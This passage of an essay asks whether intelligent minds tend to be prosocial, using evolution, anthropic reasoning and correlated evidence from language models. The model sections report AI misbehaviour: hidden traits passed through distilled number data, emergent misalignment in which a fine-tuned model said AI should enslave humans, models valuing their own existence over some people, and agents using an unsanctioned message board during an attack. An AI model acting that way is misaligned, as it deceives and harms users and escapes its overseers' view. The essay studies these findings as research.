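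However, evolution often does not converge. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both eat grubs that live inside wood. A woodpecker drills with its beak and pulls the grub out with its tongue, while an aye-aye gnaws a hole and hooks the grub out with a long, thin finger. They solved the same problem with the different anatomy they had inherited. Groups of intelligent animals could differ in a similar way, with some held together by concern for others and some by fear or strict exchange.

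Jonathan Losos, who studies convergence in lizards, says in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that adding to the lists of cases where evolution did and didn't converge no longer helps much. He wants to know why convergence happens in some cases and not in others.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists have since performed Gould's experiment on a small scale, though he thought nobody could. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day, the experimenters move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose. Every 500 generations, they freeze samples, which they can later revive to restart evolution from that point.

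All twelve populations evolved faster growth and larger cells, and many of their helpful mutations were in the same genes. But each population acquired its own set of mutations, and six evolved much higher mutation rates.

The liquid contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. By about generation 31,500, one population had evolved to use it, and its numbers increased several-fold. None of the other eleven had done so after more than 65,000 generations.

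The ability to use citrate might have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have required earlier mutations that only this population happened to have. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by reviving bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and rerunning its evolution thousands of times. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from clones of the first 15,000 generations. Citrate use evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 onwards. By then, the population must have acquired at least one mutation that made the ability easier to evolve.

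Dacia Leon and colleagues later found that citrate use would have been slightly beneficial at the start, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were spreading so quickly that a rare citrate user could not compete. Those mutations then made citrate use harmful. Further mutations, some of which probably helped the bacteria feed on acetate, a waste product, made citrate use slightly beneficial again. Competition had also eased by then, so weak citrate users survived long enough to improve.

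The result also depended on the experimental conditions. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* with citrate and little or nothing else to eat. They obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants, some after only about a dozen generations. Blount and colleagues stress that this took intense, focused selection. How readily a trait evolves can therefore depend heavily on the kind of selection.

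Other experiments begin with populations that already differ. Michael Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and grew them on a different sugar, maltose. The clones differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but after 1,000 generations their descendants were much more alike. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies, covering 17 species, and found that selection often produces similar fitness from different starting points. It does so less reliably when populations have been separated for longer or have lived in more different environments.

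Bacteria in a flask have no brains and raise no young, so these experiments can't show how often social intelligence would evolve. But the pattern in their results is a reason for caution about extrapolating from mammals and birds, which share hundreds of millions of years of history, to minds that share none of it.

### Which convergences count as replays

Powell and Mariscal think both sides have misread the evidence from convergence. They call an outcome *radically contingent* if it depends on events that would be missing from the vast majority of alternative histories. A trait that evolved many times on Earth can still be radically contingent if every lineage that evolved it relied on the same lucky inheritance.

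Powell and Mariscal's main example is *Anolis* lizards, which have separately evolved similar body types on several Caribbean islands for living in similar places, such as on twigs or tree trunks. Beatty and Losos both treated this as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal object that all the lizards started with nearly the same system for building a body, which may have led them to evolve the same body types. They call this *Gouldian repetition*, meaning that selection acts repeatedly on an inherited developmental system that could easily have been different. They call all other cases *true convergence*, and only these count as replays.

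To tell the two apart, they assess a repeated trait on three measures. *Specificity* is how much detail the separate versions share. *Independence* is how little the versions rely on the same inherited genes and developmental processes. *Scope* is how common the conditions the trait needs are likely to be, on Earth and elsewhere. Traits that score highly on all three are the best evidence against Gould.

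| Repeated trait | Specificity | Independence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers adapted to hummingbirds | High | Low | Narrow, because it requires nectar-feeding birds |
| Streamlined bodies in swimming animals | Low | High | Wide, because it requires only a fluid and a sturdy body |
| Eyes that form an image | High | Fairly high | Wide, because it requires light |

Eyes are a good example of independent evolution, although many animals use the same inherited gene, *Pax6*, to start building them. Powell and Mariscal argue that this gene doesn't determine the arrangement of the lens and retina, so it doesn't explain why that arrangement evolved repeatedly. A shared part makes cases less independent only if it helps to produce the feature in question.

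In *Theoretical Implications of Convergent Evolution*, Powell planned to extend this analysis to minds, beginning with image-forming senses such as vision and echolocation. In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), he argues that such senses, and brains able to use them, evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods. He uses "mind" in a modest sense, for a system that perceives objects and acts on them flexibly, and concludes that minds are probably a repeatable product of animal evolution, even if animal bodies are not.

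Whether social intelligence passes the same test depends on what the term includes. If it only means keeping track of companions, it has evolved in very distantly related lineages. In 2002 Elizabeth Tibbetts showed that some paper wasps recognize one another by their facial markings. The last common ancestor of wasps and vertebrates was a simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. If the term means advanced problem-solving and a motive to help companions, the clear cases are all birds and mammals, which inherited many of the same brain circuits for social behaviour. Octopuses are the best example of high intelligence outside the vertebrates, but most live alone.

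The stricter form of social intelligence could therefore be a Gouldian repetition. To show that it is, someone would have to establish both that the inherited circuits steer clever animals toward helping and that those circuits could easily have been different, which nobody has done. Until someone does, the repeated evolution of clever, helpful animals supports a conclusion about replays that start from early vertebrates and a weaker one about replays that start from the first animals, but it provides little evidence about replays that start from the first cells.

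Even if evolution started again from animals, intelligence would be only one of the ways they could survive. Dornhaus compares bumblebees, which learn to get food from many kinds of flower, with certain solitary bees that feed from a single species of cactus. The cactus bees are born knowing what to look for and waste little time on mistakes. Learning is worthwhile when conditions change, but not so fast that what an animal learns is soon useless. Dornhaus argues that we could not predict from a planet's climate or chemistry whether its animals would face such conditions, because the conditions depend largely on the other species around them.

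### What observers are bound to find

The existence of human beings is weaker evidence than it might seem that evolution produces social intelligence, because an intelligent species can only find itself on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare a universe where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one where it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both, every civilization finds that evolution produced its ancestors, so human existence doesn't help to decide which universe we live in.

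Traits outside human ancestry can provide evidence, because human observers would exist without them. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose it evolves on either 1 per cent or all of the planets that have observers, and the two possibilities seem equally likely beforehand. Finding it on Earth makes the second a hundred times as likely as the first.

Crows, elephants and octopuses are not human ancestors, so human observers could have existed even if these animals had never become intelligent. Their tool use and problem-solving are therefore evidence that such abilities are not extraordinarily hard to evolve from a worm-like animal with a simple nervous system.

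The bias still affects whatever these animals inherited from ancestors they share with humans. Neurons might have needed enormous luck to evolve, and so might some obscure feature of the common ancestor that later made large brains possible. It might also be very hard for evolution to get from a crow's intelligence to a human's. The lack of a second technological species is only weak evidence of this, because humans now occupy that niche and may have helped drive their closest relatives to extinction.

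A similar bias may affect the evidence about social motives, though Shulman and Bostrom don't discuss it. Science needs language, teaching and large numbers of individuals who pool what they know, so perhaps only social species develop it. Suppose intelligent animals are solitary and indifferent to one another on nine planets out of ten, and only the social ones on the tenth produce scientists. Every scientist would then belong to an intelligent, social species, and might conclude that intelligence and sociability go together everywhere. Human sociability is therefore weak evidence about intelligent animals in general. Crows and elephants are better evidence, except where their social motives depend on something they and humans inherited from a common ancestor.

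All this relies on the *self-sampling assumption*, which is that observers should reason as if they had been drawn at random from all observers of some kind. The rival *self-indication assumption* is that anyone who exists should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to create ten people or a thousand. Under the self-indication assumption, one of those people, knowing nothing else, should think a thousand is a hundred times as likely as ten.

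Under the self-indication assumption, human existence is very strong evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily. It could outweigh evidence favouring the opposite conclusion by a trillion trillion to one, which many people would find hard to accept. But it favours only hypotheses with many observers like us, so it isn't evidence about how many intelligent minds are unlike us.

### Hard steps and the age of the Earth

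In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the date of our arrival suggests we were very lucky. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun's stable life is about ten billion years. There is no obvious reason why evolution and the burning of a star should take similar lengths of time. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter thought it more plausible that intelligence usually takes far longer, so that most stars burn out before it evolves, and on the few planets where it does evolve, it tends to appear late.

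In his model, evolution has to pass through several *hard steps*, each of which would usually take longer than the planet remains habitable. Let λ be the small chance per unit of time that a step happens once the previous one has. The chance of completing n steps in order by time t is roughly

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

Among the planets that succeed within the total available time T, the fraction that have done so by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. The chances λ cancel out, so the date of success depends on the number of hard steps but not on their difficulty.

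By current estimates, the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, assumed 1.1 billion years and seven hard steps. As Shulman and Bostrom report, he found that only 21 per cent of the planets that evolve intelligence would then do so as early as Earth did. If T is 5.5 billion years, t/T is 0.8, and the formula gives the same result, since 0.8⁷ is 0.21. With twenty steps, it gives only about 1 per cent. The timing is therefore evidence against many hard steps, but it is compatible with a few of any difficulty.

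Hanson illustrates this with someone who has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Suppose there are two locks, one that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a hundred. The picker opens both within the hour about once in 2,000 attempts. In the successful attempts, each lock takes about 20 minutes on average, with 20 minutes left over. If the second lock took a million hours on average, success would be far rarer, but the average times in successful attempts would be about the same.

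Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) extended Carter's argument in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. According to Inference's *A lonely universe*, they used the dates of four transitions: the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They concluded that the expected time for these transitions probably exceeds the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. But on planets where intelligence evolves, the timing of the transitions looks much the same however hard they are, so the dates can't show that the expected time is that long. The many orders of magnitude come largely from the assumption, made before looking at the dates, that very long times are as plausible as shorter ones.

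Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may be no hard steps. They suggest that humans arrived late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them, for example by accumulating oxygen, and that each transition might have happened fairly soon after conditions allowed it.

Proponents of hard steps often point to transitions that seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues argue that this doesn't show the transitions were improbable, because other origins may have left no trace. For example, the ancestor of plants acquired its light-harvesting structures by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years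 ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them. A successful first lineage can also leave no opportunity for later ones, or change the environment so that the same step can't happen again.

These alternatives are plausible, but Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Robin Hanson replies that a model with roughly three to nine hard steps explains the record reasonably well and can also include delays and changes in the environment. Both accounts could be partly right.

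Mills and colleagues also question whether human intelligence is as exceptional as it seems, since other animals show many of its components. Their list of features often used to characterize human-like intelligence includes prosociality, so a link between such intelligence and prosociality would be true by definition.

The hard-steps model and its rival both concern how often intelligence evolves, so neither settles the coupling claim, which concerns what intelligent minds are like. Intelligence might evolve on one planet in a billion or on almost every planet, and in either case most intelligent minds might be caring, or few might be.

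### Minds that evolution does not make

If replays of evolution from many different starting points nearly always produced intelligent animals that cared for one another, that would be strong evidence about other evolved minds. The evidence would extend to engineered minds only if whatever caused the pattern also operated in engineering.

Some features of evolved solutions carry over to engineered ones. Sharks and torpedoes both have tapered shapes because water resists them in the same way. Other features don't carry over, such as the flapping of birds' and bats' wings, since airliners keep theirs fixed. Concern for others would carry over as streamlining does only if intelligent action itself created a need that nothing else could meet. Long-term dealings with partners create a need for reliable cooperation, but an agent can also meet that need by calculating its own advantage.

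Engineers could use evolution to make a mind without recreating the conditions that favoured care. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of activity in all animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. They suggest that engineers could avoid much of this computation by selecting directly for abstract reasoning and problem-solving, in an artificial environment very different from the one our ancestors evolved in. That environment might not include young to raise or companions to help.

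## Language models as further cases

A mind built by engineers might seem to fill the gap in the sample. A *language model* is a program that has learned to predict text, and the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write software, solve hard mathematical problems and discuss ethics. They don't reproduce or have kin, and natural selection did not shape them. Yet they usually answer politely, offer help and refuse to assist with crimes. If they became considerate because they became intelligent, they would be the evidence that premise 3, the claim about minds in general, has lacked.

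The difficulty lies in how developers make language models. In *pretraining*, developers adjust a neural network's billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next piece of text well across trillions of words, most of which people wrote. The result is a *base model*. In *post-training*, they adjust the parameters further so that the model behaves like a helpful assistant, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. A model has therefore learned a great deal about human values, and been rewarded for acting on some of them, before anyone tests it for kindness.

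### Copying without descent

*Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) notes that Galton's objection to Tylor's table applied to exchange between peoples as well as to common descent. *Computational Typology* (2025) makes the same distinction for languages, which can share a feature because they inherited it from a parent language or because their speakers were in contact. Japanese, for example, borrowed thousands of words from Chinese, though the two languages are not known to be related.

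Language models are not independent of humans, because they have borrowed from humans on an enormous scale. A correction for ancestry would miss this dependence, since the models have no place on the tree of life. As a comparison, suppose a traveller finds an isolated people who share food with strangers, then learns that they took the custom from a book left by an earlier visitor. These people show that the custom can spread through a book, but they are not a second independent origin of it.

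The formula for correlated cases shows roughly how little a copy adds. If the attitudes of humans and of a language model toward others had a correlation of 0.8 (a made-up figure), the two together would count as 2 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 1.11 independent cases, so the model would add about a ninth of a case to what humans already provide.

Human text contains kindness, but also threats, swindles and the speeches of tyrants, and a base model can continue a torturer's monologue as well as a nurse's. Pretraining supplies many characters, and post-training makes one of them the default. An assistant's considerate manner therefore comes from both the people who wrote about considerate characters and the developers who picked one. It shows that a model can acquire this manner, but not that intelligent models tend to be considerate.

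### Why models resemble one another

Developers have released thousands of language models, but these are not independent of one another either. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), which gave questionnaires to eight models, warns that they share pretraining texts, post-training recipes and "distillation ancestry". It therefore reports how far the models agree and how each one changes between conditions, and does not treat them as a random sample.

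The training texts of different language models overlap because developers draw on the same internet. Many start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and add Wikipedia, books and computer code. Two companies that have never shared data can therefore still train on many of the same sentences.

Companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba also publish the parameters of some of their models, and anyone can *fine-tune* these models, which means training them a little more on new examples. Fine-tuned versions of the same model start from identical parameters, much as sister species start from one ancestor.

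*Distillation*, training one model on the output of another, also makes models alike. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples generated with its own model R1. Each of these versions has, in effect, two parents, so a branching tree can't represent its history. Distillation can also happen by accident, because the web now contains a lot of text that models wrote.

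In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that distillation can pass on traits with no visible trace in the text. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained more than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" from the same base model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60 per cent afterwards. Harmful dispositions passed through numbers in the same way.

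The transfer generally failed when teacher and student were built on different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained a pattern specific to one set of parameters. Cloud and colleagues also proved a limited version of the result. When teacher and student start from the same parameters and the teacher has taken one small training step, a small step of imitation on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait and will usually move it closer.

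Researchers disagree about how general this effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. It also notes that OpenAI, whose models showed the effect reliably, does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the attribution is right, models pass on fewer hidden traits than the owl experiment suggests, though they would still copy whatever is visible in the text.

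### A family tree of models

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics to work out how models are related from their output alone. They treated each model as a population, each fragment of text as a gene, and each possible continuation as an allele, a variant of that gene. They cut off lines of mathematics or code after 20 to 100 characters and had each model continue 128 of these fragments 32 times. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, because models divide words into pieces differently.

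The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

Here P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's continuations of fragment g that begin with a, P₂(a|g) is the same share for the second model, and the sums run over all fragments and continuations. Suppose one fragment has two possible continuations. One model gives them 70 and 30 per cent of the time, and the other gives each half the time. Their similarity S is 0.5 ÷ √(0.58 × 0.5) = 0.93. It would be 1 if the shares were identical and 0 if the models never gave the same continuation. The distance between two models is −log S, and a standard algorithm turns a table of distances into a tree.

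Yax and colleagues first tried this on five models that descended from Mistral 7B and whose makers had published how they were built. The method recovered the true tree from the mathematical fragments, but when it used code, it found the right branches and put the root in the wrong place. They then applied it to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and it grouped most of them into their known families.

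One cluster, however, contained models from different families. OPT, Pythia and a small Falcon model came from three organizations, and none was built from another, but each organization had trained its model on its own version of Common Crawl. The method placed them close together, as if they had a common ancestor, because it measures resemblance and doesn't distinguish shared parameters from shared text. This matters less for counting independent cases than for writing a history, since either kind of resemblance lowers the count.

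Distances between models also predicted their scores on standard tests. When Yax and colleagues fitted the prediction to all but one family of models and applied it to the family left out, it accounted for about 48 per cent of the variation in scores. An observer who knows how some models perform can therefore make a fair guess about the rest, so the models are not independent cases.

The comparison with biology is inexact in some ways. Ancestral species are usually extinct, but the sample included Mistral 7B alongside its own descendants. Closed models are also harder to place in the family tree because their chat interfaces add hidden text around each fragment.

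### Shared mistakes

Two good models will agree on many correct answers whatever their history, so agreement on wrong answers is better evidence of shared history. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models on another 14,042. When two models in the larger group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random guessing. In the smaller group the figures were 60 and 33 per cent.

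When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture (network design). But accurate models had similar errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

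A modest part of this agreement could be a kind of convergence rather than copying. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models can choose the same one independently. If the answer key contains a mistake, two good models will also agree on the correct answer and both be marked wrong.

In a separate test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They also rated 450 of these résumé-job pairs themselves, subtracted their own ratings from each model's, and calculated how strongly the differences correlated from one model to another. Between models from different companies, they estimated a typical correlation of 0.65. If all 20 models were correlated this strongly with each other, their effective sample size would be 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.65) ≈ 1.5, and adding more models of the same kind would hardly increase it. The true effective sample size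 is probably somewhat higher, because any quirk in the human ratings affects the differences for all 20 models and makes the models look more alike.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, directly calculated an effective sample size for nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A judgment counted as an error if it differed from the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. By a similar calculation, ten people judging the same items would be equivalent to about 5.8 independent votes.

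When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the effective number fell to 1.93. Models from the same company had correlations of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Company names seem to be as poor a guide to independence among models as taxonomic ranks are among species. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

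Some of these "errors" were probably reasonable minority readings of ambiguous sentences. On items where at least 80 per cent of the people had agreed, the effective number was slightly higher, at 2.67. More importantly, effective sample size depends on the question, and these questions were about sentences and résumés, so the figure of 2.18 can't be applied to whether models care about others. If developers all train their models toward the same idea of a good assistant, the models could be even more alike in whether they care about others than in their mistakes.

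### Similar answers to open questions

Questions without a correct answer come closer to testing attitudes. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 models and described 25 of them in detail. Each of the 25 answered 100 open-ended requests, 50 times per request. The researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent meaning and scored their similarity, with 1 for identical meanings. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and other identical phrases.

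Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. If each model had its own distinctive style, all 50 would have come from one model. The researchers leave the cause open but mention shared data and contamination by model-written text as possibilities.

Their measure probably exaggerates the effect. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request will be somewhat similar because they share a topic and format. They selected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of these still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains after correcting for this.

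Schaeffer and colleagues also note that nobody gave the same requests to people. In their own test, 15 newer models wrote 750 metaphors about time, and about 80 per cent of them compared time to a river. English speakers have made that comparison for centuries, so people might often choose it too. Without human answers to the same requests, nobody can say how much of the uniformity the models inherited from human text and how much training added.

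### Instances and systems

Developers can run one model thousands of times at once, which makes it easy to overcount independent minds. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents running in separate computing environments used an unsanctioned message board during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. These agents ran related models, so they were not 1,200 independent minds.

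Psychologists who experiment on models have met the same problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated answers from one model can be independent draws from that model's range of possible answers, but they all come from the same parameters and training. If a model shares a sum of money in 900 of 1,000 runs, the experimenter has a precise estimate of how often this model shares under this prompt, but only one case as evidence about models in general.

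*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls treating such answers as separate participants pseudoreplication. The right unit depends on the question, so it is the prompt in a study of how wording affects one model and the model in a comparison of models. The paper suggests using at least 20 models for stable estimates of how much models vary. But 20 models from the same few families would meet this threshold and still have the dependence that Kim and colleagues measured.

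### Cooperation in experimental games

If more capable language models were consistently more generous than less capable ones with similar training, that would be some evidence for a link between intelligence and prosocial drives, even though the models are not independent of one another. The results so far are mixed.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. In one of its games, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pool. The pool doubles, and the players share it equally. In a group of four, for example, a player who contributes 100 points gets 50 of them back and gives the others 150 in total. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping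 the points.

OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of runs, while the company's reasoning model o1 contributed in 20 per cent. GPT-4o also contributed much less often when Li and Shirado instructed it to think in several steps before deciding. They found the same tendency across six games and in models from other developers. In 2025, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues obtained a similar result with repeated games in which players could also punish or reward one another. Some ordinary models cooperated well in these games, but the o1 models often did not.

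Giorgio Piatti and colleagues got a different result in 2024 with a different kind of game, in which groups of identical models managed a shared resource, such as a lake full of fish, over many simulated months. If the group took too much, the fish died out and everyone lost. Most models overfished, and only the most powerful ones sometimes kept the fish from dying out.

These findings fit together if more capable models are better at working out which actions benefit the player. In the lake scenario, restraint benefits a player because one who helps empty the lake has nothing to catch next month. In a single round of the points game, contributing never leaves a player better off. One would expect this pattern from the calculating cooperator of Axelrod and Hamilton's analysis, who helps as long as helping brings a return, but not if reasoning itself produced concern for others.

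But training can explain the results just as well. GPT-4o may contribute because its developers rewarded agreeable answers. Developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematics and programming problems that have correct solutions, and in game theory textbooks the correct solution to this game is to keep the points, so a reasoning model may have treated the request as an exam question. The points are also worth nothing to a model, so it had nothing to lose by giving or keeping them. The experiments do count against the claim that more reasoning always makes a model more generous. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, and later models have been trained differently, so the percentages may no longer hold.

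### Values and scale

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked in *Utility Engineering* whether models have values of their own or just repeat opinions. They presented models with pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a certain number of lives, and recorded which one the model preferred. They then tested whether a single scale of value could account for all of a model's choices, which is impossible if, for example, the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The choices of larger and more capable models fit a single scale better.

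Preferences can be consistent without being kind, as when a miser ranks every outcome by how much money it brings him. Some of the values that Mazeika and colleagues inferred were unattractive. GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth several times as much as lives in others, and some models appeared to value their own existence above the wellbeing of certain people. These estimates come from forced choices, in which even a model disposed to treat all lives equally has to name one option. A slight habit in how it picks can look like a strong preference once the researchers convert it into an exchange rate.

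Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have more similar values. This could be because intelligence pushes minds toward the same values, but more capable models also learn more thoroughly from largely overlapping texts. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models also make more similar mistakes, which hardly suggests that intelligence leads minds in general to the same wrong answers. As models improve, their agreement on values may become less informative because it increasingly reflects the texts they share.

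### How easily the disposition changes

If intelligence sustained concern for others, a model that kept its intelligence should be hard to turn malicious. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all of which showed an assistant answering a coding request with insecure code and not telling the user. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of ordinary questions. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it recommended something dangerous to a user who was bored. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

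Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a security class. The model had apparently generalized from the deception in the examples rather than from the code. Six thousand short examples are tiny compared with the trillions of words in the model's original training, so they probably removed little of its general ability, but they still changed how it treated people on subjects far from programming.

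The change seems to draw on patterns the model already had. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that fine-tuning of this kind strengthened an internal feature that is otherwise most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but uneven, so a model can become hostile on some questions but not others. They could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal activity on the same questions before the narrow fine-tuning.

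This evidence makes it hard to argue that intelligence keeps an assistant's goodwill stable. It doesn't show that the goodwill is fake, since injuries and drugs can also change a kind person's character. But if a single change in training can alter a model's answers about history, boredom and government all at once, those answers are not independent evidence, and a hundred tests of kindness in one model may largely measure the same thing.

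### Two readings of a helpful model

Someone who believes the coupling claim can cite the success of post-training as support. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a capable assistant by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. On this view, so little training was enough because the helpful character was already present in the base model. To predict what people write, a network has to represent what they want, fear and suffer, and any system that understands these things well may be easily led to take them into account. If so, learning can produce concern for others without kin, childhood or death, and the conditions that all animals share are not necessary for it.

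On the other reading, the helpful character was present because the training text contained it. A network that learns to predict human text will acquire a model of helpful humans whether or not intelligence tends to produce helpfulness. It will also acquire a model of spiteful humans, and Betley and colleagues showed that a little training can bring one out. The ease of post-training therefore shows only that kindness is easy to find in human text, which was not in dispute.

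Both readings predict that a large model trained on human text and rewarded for being helpful will be helpful, so studying more such models can't show which reading is right. The inheritance reading has an advantage because it relies only on known causes, namely the human text and the rewards. The other reading adds a tendency of intelligence itself, which none of the results above requires.

A language model that has learned from human books belongs with humans when we count cases of kind intelligence. A defender of counting models separately might reply that children also learn kindness from other people, and we still count humans as a case. That is true, but we count all human cultures as one case because they belong to a single species.

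Bad behaviour in language models, like dominance and kindness in animals, counts for less as evidence about minds in general when it has a shared source. Models that lie or threaten in tests were trained on thousands of stories about liars and about machines that turn on their makers, so their lies and threats are weak evidence. A motive copied from those stories can still do as much harm as one that arose independently.

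### What a more independent case would need

A better test would start with a system that learned from something other than the words of a social animal. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without imitating human games. It became stronger than any human player, but it could only make moves in board games, which gave it no opportunity to be kind.

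So the system would also need companions and ways to help them, and its training must not reward it for helping, or the experimenters would only find behavior they had trained into it. As with the marmosets and their sliding board, they would need control conditions to show that the system acts for the recipient's sake. They would check whether it still helps when it gets nothing in return, and whether it performs the same action when nobody benefits.

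In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind ran an experiment that meets some of these requirements. Two neural networks learned by trial and error to play simple video games, each rewarded only for its own score. In one game they gathered apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other player from the game. In another they were wolves hunting prey, and a wolf scored more if its partner was nearby at the capture. When the researchers used larger networks, which can learn more complicated strategies, the apple gatherers became more aggressive and the wolves cooperated more.

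Human text played no part in this, and the effect of greater ability changed direction with the rewards, which is consistent with agents simply getting better at scoring. But these networks were far too limited to count as intelligent in the sense that the coupling claim requires, and both games came from the same laboratory and used the same learning method. A convincing result would need to compare systems at many levels of ability, with everything else about their training held constant, and then repeat the comparison several times with different designs, environments and builders.

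Language models could still contribute evidence if developers controlled their training data. A developer could train models of increasing size on text without any descriptions of people helping one another, and test whether the larger ones still began to help. This would be expensive, and removing the descriptions well would be very hard. People write recipes, repair manuals and textbooks to help readers do something, and even the grammar of a polite request implies that the listener might be willing to help.

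## What correlated cases can establish about possible minds

The existence of a kind ape can prove that a caring intelligence is possible, but it leaves open whether most intelligent machines will care about anyone. Arguments about intelligence and concern for others often confuse such claims. This section separates four of them, because they need different evidence and because dependence between cases weakens the support for some much more than for others.

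| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does dependence between cases matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Some mind is both intelligent and prosocial | One sound case | No |
| Some intelligent mind lacks prosocial drives | One sound case, or a convincing argument that such a mind could exist | No |
| Most minds of a stated kind have both traits | A representative sample of that kind and a rule for weighting its members | Yes, a great deal |
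| Intelligence causes prosocial drives | Comparisons in which intelligence changes and other causes stay the same | Yes, mainly when the cases share another cause of helping |

### What one case can prove

An *existence proof* is a case that shows something is possible by being an instance of it. An engineer who designs bridges and gives a kidney to a stranger proves that a mind can be intelligent and care about others. If her nine siblings are just as clever and generous, the proof is no stronger or weaker. One case is enough, so the proof holds equally well whether the effective sample size is one or fifty.

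The case must be sound, meaning that the mind really has both traits. A hundred accounts of a helpful dolphin don't establish this if they all repeat one sailor's story, so dependence can still matter among observations of a single animal.

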